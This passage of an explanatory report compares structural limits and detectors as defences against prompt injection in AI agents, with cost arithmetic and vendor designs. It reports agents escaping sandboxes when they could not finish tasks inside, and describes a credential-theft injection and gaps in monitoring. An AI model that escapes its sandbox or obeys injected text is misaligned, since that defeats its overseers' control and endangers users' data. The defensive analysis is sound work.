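A file limit that keeps the agent out of the credentials folder would leave it with no credentials to send. A network limit that refuses unlisted addresses would block the transfer even if the agent had read the file. Both limits work regardless of who asked or why. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* likewise concludes that these controls must prevent credential theft even when the request appears authorised.

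Anthropic calls such limits the only defence that holds here, which is a little too strong, because a detector that ignored the user's intent and looked for credentials leaving the computer could have raised an alarm. The network limit alone would have let the credentials out if the attacker had chosen an address at an allowed domain, as in the Cowork case. Someone who can talk a user into pasting a prompt might also talk the user into widening a permission, unless an administrator has set limits that the user can't change.

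After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The staff then added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Isolation that hides an attack

Cowork's virtual machine also hides the code it runs from endpoint detection software, which companies install to monitor the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Everything inside the virtual machine appears to that software as one opaque process.

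Limited monitoring can make the other gaps last longer, though it doesn't let an attacker do anything new. In the Cowork theft, the command that uploaded the file ran inside the virtual machine, where the company's security software couldn't examine it. The exported event logs would reach administrators only after the upload.

Operators could respond by monitoring the virtual machine's boundary as well as its interior. Anthropic's proxies can already inspect incoming tool results, and a proxy that handles every outgoing request could record those requests too. Operators could also run a sensor inside the machine that sends out reports as events happen, although an attacker with full control of the machine might be able to disable it.

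Another response is to isolate less. Anthropic moved locally installed tool connectors out of Cowork's virtual machine, partly because they were harder to audit there. Administrators now decide which connectors to allow, but the virtual machine no longer contains any that turn out to be malicious.

### Gaps that close and errors that don't

Each of these failures can be repeated. Before the fix, every copy of Cowork had the same flaw, and an attacker who knew about it only needed to get the model to follow the injected instructions. Afterwards, the proxy rejected uploads to other people's accounts, however persuasive the injection was. Claude Code had a similar problem. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three vulnerabilities that all arose because the software processed a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed each one by delaying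 that step until the user agreed.

Detector errors can't be eliminated in this way. Auto mode's judge missed fewer of Apollo Research's attacks once it had more information, but it still missed some. Anthropic accepts that any probabilistic defence will miss something. But a detector may catch an attack nobody anticipated, including one that uses only permitted actions, whereas a structural limit with a gap lets through every attack that uses the gap.

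Outsiders have found several of the important structural gaps so far. Anthropic observes that established components, such as virtual machines, held up well across its products, while the parts it had built itself failed, including the custom proxy that enforced Cowork's allowlist. Operators can therefore focus their testing on new code and the lists and labels it relies on, but few tests have used adaptive attackers, so it is hard to know how many gaps remain.

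Engineers can close only some of these gaps. They can tie requests to an account, remove expired domains, keep credentials out of reach and restore some visibility. They can also catch a wrong amount if an independent record of the right one exists. But no fixed rule can distinguish an unwanted meeting from a welcome one, or stop a person from believing a misleading summary. In those cases, a limit can only reduce the harm a mistake causes.

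## How limits and detectors are combined

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all expect some prompt injections to succeed, and all combine limits with detectors. Each reasons about the combination differently, which affects what it designs first.

### What each company puts first

Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it prefers deterministic defences because they provide guarantees. It can't use them everywhere, since deterministic detection of injections is still an open research problem, so it also uses probabilistic measures that make attacks harder. The guarantees can be narrow, as in Microsoft's response to Johann Rehberger's report that injected text could leak a user's data through an image link. Microsoft blocked that route and similar ones, such as certain untrusted links. Injected text can still mislead the model, but it can't leak data through the blocked routes.

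OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares prompt injection to social engineering, the deception of people. The most effective attacks now read like ordinary office correspondence, and one email that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in 50% of tests. To catch such an email, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore treats an agent like a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so separate software limits how much the worker can refund.

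A message that deceives one copy of an agent might deceive a thousand copies within minutes, whereas a dishonest customer has to deceive human workers one at a time. A $100 limit on each copy would then allow a loss of $100,000, so the operator also needs a limit on the total across all copies.

OpenAI combines this comparison with source-sink analysis, an older method from software security. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). For the invoice assistant, suppliers' emails are sources and the payment tool is a sink. A defence can remove the source, restrict the sink or, like ChatGPT's Safe Url, check what passes between them. If Safe Url detects that a web request would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks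 the request and tells the agent to try another way. OpenAI says that in most cases it knows of, the model's training stops the attack before this check is needed, though it may not know about attacks that succeeded unnoticed.

Anthropic's May 2026 recommendation gives the firmest order of priority, which is to limit the agent's environment first and steer the model's behaviour second. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view. Anthropic divides risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance, but the possible damage grows as agents gain access to more systems, and only limits on the environment cap it. Where no such limit is available, developers have to rely more on training and classifiers. Anthropic says it designed auto mode for that situation.

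These approaches often lead to the same design. Someone following Anthropic's order would start by keeping the bank password away from the invoice assistant and capping its spending. OpenAI recommends asking what controls would apply to a human in the agent's place. For a junior bookkeeper, those controls would probably include the same cap and a second signature on large payments.

### Can a limit ever be certain?

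Some security specialists question how firm structural limits are. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls even a sandbox's guarantee weak, because agents have escaped from sandboxes. Some were told to escape, and others did so because they couldn't finish their task inside. Anthropic has seen its own models escape for the second reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reports similar doubts from Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security. Fogel said that in some attacks an allowlist helped the attacker, because the necessary commands were already on it. In others, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox.

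A stronger version of this argument is that all agent security is probabilistic. Software has bugs, and people make exceptions when a limit gets in their way, as many Claude Code users did when they turned off permission checks. On this view, a hard limit is one more layer with some chance of failing, and operators should add independent layers instead of pursuing guarantees.

Structural limits and detectors fail in different ways. A policy gate allows a payment to an unlisted account only if something is broken or someone has changed the rule, whereas a detector can miss the same payment while working exactly as designed. An operator can check the gate's code and its list of approved accounts for faults before an attacker finds them, but can't identify in advance every text that a detector will misjudge.

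Formal verification can reduce the chance of a fault in the gate. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine with machine-checked verification. Its developers test the surrounding sandbox by fuzzing, which means feeding it large numbers of unexpected inputs. Fuzzing can find bugs but can't prove that none remain, so the assurance is stronger for the engine than for the sandbox.

Even with verification, people can still make exceptions. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* suggests putting an expiry date on an agent's permission to act alone, so that a forgotten exception ends by itself. After that date, the agent again needs approval for each action until the person responsible renews the permission.

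### When layers multiply protection

The case for adding layers depends on how independent their failures are. Suppose two detectors examine every payment and either can block it. A fraudulent payment goes through only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. But if the second misses 80% of the attacks that got past the first, 8% get past both, so the second adds very little. Each detector would have a 10% miss rate in separate tests in either case, so to learn what the second adds, an operator has to test it on the attacks that the first one missed.

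Layers also affect false alarms, and the effect depends on how software combines their verdicts. The figures below assume two independent detectors, each with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Rule for blocking | Attacks missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector can block | 1% | About 2% |
| Both detectors must agree | 19% | 0.01% |

Auto mode's two-stage judge follows the second rule, so its slower stage cut false alarms but raised misses. Adding a detector this way makes the agent less tiresome to use but also less safe.

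Layers that all read the same text are the hardest to make independent. Suppose an email says that the user agreed to a supplier's new bank details last Thursday. The claim could mislead the agent, a classifier that screens the email, and a judge that reads it before assessing the payment. The agent may then repeat the claim in its approval prompt and mislead the user too, so a single lie could defeat all four layers. Using models from different developers might help a little, but none of them would have independent evidence of what the user agreed to.

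Withholding the email from the judge, as Anthropic does with tool outputs in auto mode, removes one shared cause of failure. A list of confirmed accounts removes another, because the payment software never reads the email. The list can still fail if, for example, someone has already added the fraudster's account, but a more persuasive email won't make the software ignore the list. A detector and a structural limit are therefore more likely to fail independently than two detectors are.

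Structural limits can also share a cause of failure. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Four depend on the operating system inside the machine, so an attacker who took full control of that system could defeat all four at once. Anthropic deliberately keeps these four minimal. It enforces the other two from outside the machine, so only those two can be counted on against such an attacker.

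Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends combining many measures, but warns that they make a system more complex, can slow it down, sometimes block legitimate work and need continued testing and tuning.

### An expected-loss example

If *p* is the chance of a successful attack and *D* is the most it can cost, the expected loss is at most *p* × *D*. Suppose the invoice assistant has a 2% chance of being successfully attacked over some period, and the spending limits below apply to that whole period.

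| Most the agent can spend | Expected loss at 2% | Expected loss at 1% | Saved by halving the attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Up to $2 | Up to $1 | Up to $1 |
| $2,000 | Up to $40 | Up to $20 | Up to $20 |
| $20,000 | Up to $400 | Up to $200 | Up to $200 |

If the attack rate is 2%, a detector that halves it is worth up to $200 to a user whose agent has open access to $20,000, but at most $1 to a user with a $100 cap. Without a cap, a detector would have to cut the rate to 0.01% to give the same protection as the $100 cap alone. But the cap would also force the assistant to ask before paying the $640 paper bill. A user who raises the cap to avoid such questions benefits more from a good detector.

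The cap also protects against a bad estimate. Measured attack rates vary widely with the test, so the true chance might be 10% instead of 2%. The expected loss would then rise to at most $10 with the cap and $2,000 without it.

The same arithmetic can include the objection that limits have bugs. If there is an independent 1% chance that the cap doesn't work and the attacker can take the full $20,000, the expected loss is up to

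2% × (99% × $100 + 1% × $20,000) = $5.98

A small chance of a bug in the cap therefore triples the expected loss and accounts for most of the remaining risk. The expected loss is still far below $400. Testing the cap would now reduce it more than lowering the limit from $100 to $50.

The calculation doesn't work for harms that have no price, such as revealing a medical record or giving a stranger someone's home address, because the answer would depend on an invented figure. Even for money, a 2% chance of losing $20,000 has the same average as a certain loss of $400, although the first could wipe out a user's savings. In such cases, the operator has to decide what chance of the worst outcome is acceptable, or whether the agent should have the capability at all. Anthropic made this kind of decision in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it considered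 the possible damage too great.

### Matching the defence to the side effect

An operator can choose the main defence for each side effect by asking whether the effect can be undone and whether a fixed rule can separate good cases from bad ones.

A hard limit is the better choice when an effect is irreversible and the rule is easy to state, because the damage from a detector's miss would be permanent and the rule blocks little legitimate work. A detector is more useful when the decision depends on meaning, because a fixed rule will block too much or allow too much. The detector's errors do less damage when software can hold the effect or someone can undo it.

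Effects are difficult to control when they are irreversible and their harm depends on meaning, such as telling a buyer where the user lives. Holding the action before it takes effect gives a detector time to check it. If the action cannot be held, a person should decide, provided that such requests are rare enough for the person to pay attention and the approval prompt shows enough to judge them. If either condition fails, the safest course is to withhold the capability.

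| Side effect | Reversible? | Can a fixed rule decide? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an unlisted account | Rarely | Yes | A policy gate refuses it |
| Sending a password to an outsider | No | Yes | The agent never has access to the password |
| Paying a listed supplier's unusual bill | Sometimes | Only partly | A spending cap, with a detector during a hold |
| Sending a routine reply | Only before it leaves | No | A detector during a short hold |
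| Editing a document | Yes, with a backup | No | A detector, with the backup out of the agent's reach |
| Adding a supplier to the confirmed list | Yes, until a payment goes out | No | A person checks with the supplier |
| Permanently deleting a file | No | Only if the agent never needs to | A person approves it, or the agent can't delete |

Some actions can be replaced with ones that are easier to undo. *Tips for Leaders* gives the example of an agent that disables unused firewall rules instead of deleting them, so that someone can restore a rule the company still needs. Cowork similarly has a setting that lets the agent read and change files but not delete them.

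According to Help Net Security, guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute calls for human review of high-impact actions regardless of the software's confidence score, and lets low-impact actions run unattended if the score is high. Ignoring the score for serious actions makes sense because text that deceives an agent can also make it more confident. McKerchar likewise recommends automatic approval for safe, frequent actions and human approval for rare, irreversible ones. He also recommends that only a person be able to approve changes the agent proposes to its own tools, credentials or network access, since each change alters what the agent can do in every later task.

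### How current products compare

OpenAI's dots largely follow this division. Each runs on its own cloud computer, and users can write rules about when it must ask permission, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. Dots always need the user's explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before dots act. Human approval suits purchases through ChatGPT Wallet because most people buy things fairly rarely and can easily check the details.

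However, dots can also make approved purchases without the Wallet, using cards saved on merchants' websites. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* points this out and advises users to tell their dot never to buy anything without explicit approval, whatever the payment method, and to treat a budget as a limit, not as permission to spend. Unless software outside the model enforces these rules, they are only instructions, which the model may fail to follow.

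Claude Code fits the division less well. Auto mode, a detector, is now the default on most plans, whereas the sandbox was optional when McKerchar described it in spring 2026. This reverses the order Anthropic recommends, and Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for it. One reason to rely on a detector here is that fixed rules can't easily cover the commands a coding agent runs. Another is that programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. But neither reason applies to credential theft, which limiting file access can prevent. Cowork fits the division better because its virtual machine is always on.

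Meta's Muse requests the user's approval before each such purchase, but a single standing permission from Matt Robb covered every message that revealed his address. Judged by reversibility, the address needed at least as much protection as a purchase, because revealing it is harder to undo than buying goods that can often be returned.

### How far CaMeL's ideas have spread

In spring 2026, McKerchar checked products including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI, and found no mainstream agent product that had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model design. That finding became partly out of date on 20 May, when Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. The release includes provenance labels, checks before each tool call and a quarantined model, so it shares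 most of CaMeL's main parts, but not the advance plan.

Microsoft marks the feature as experimental, and developers have to switch it on and label their own data sources. If they forget to label one, the software treats its data as trusted and public, so an outsider's text could influence a payment without triggering a check. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would be safer but would block more legitimate work until developers finished labelling.

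Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a second trial in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that programmers run from the command line. The feature is off unless the user sets an experimental flag, and it covers only some of the tools from GitHub's server. That server can now label the data it returns. It labels everything from a private repository as trusted, although an employee could have copied an outsider's text there.

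To extend the labels to another service, someone has to describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from the tool's inputs to its outputs, and choose or write a policy. Microsoft has published software that helps with this and wants to make labels part of the MCP standard so that tool makers could supply them.

In July, the newsletter *Data Security & AI Report* (rodneymhungu, 2026) still listed Microsoft's information-flow control as "neither product nor preview". As of mid-2026, these designs had reached mainstream developer tools only as experiments, though companies may have gone further since.
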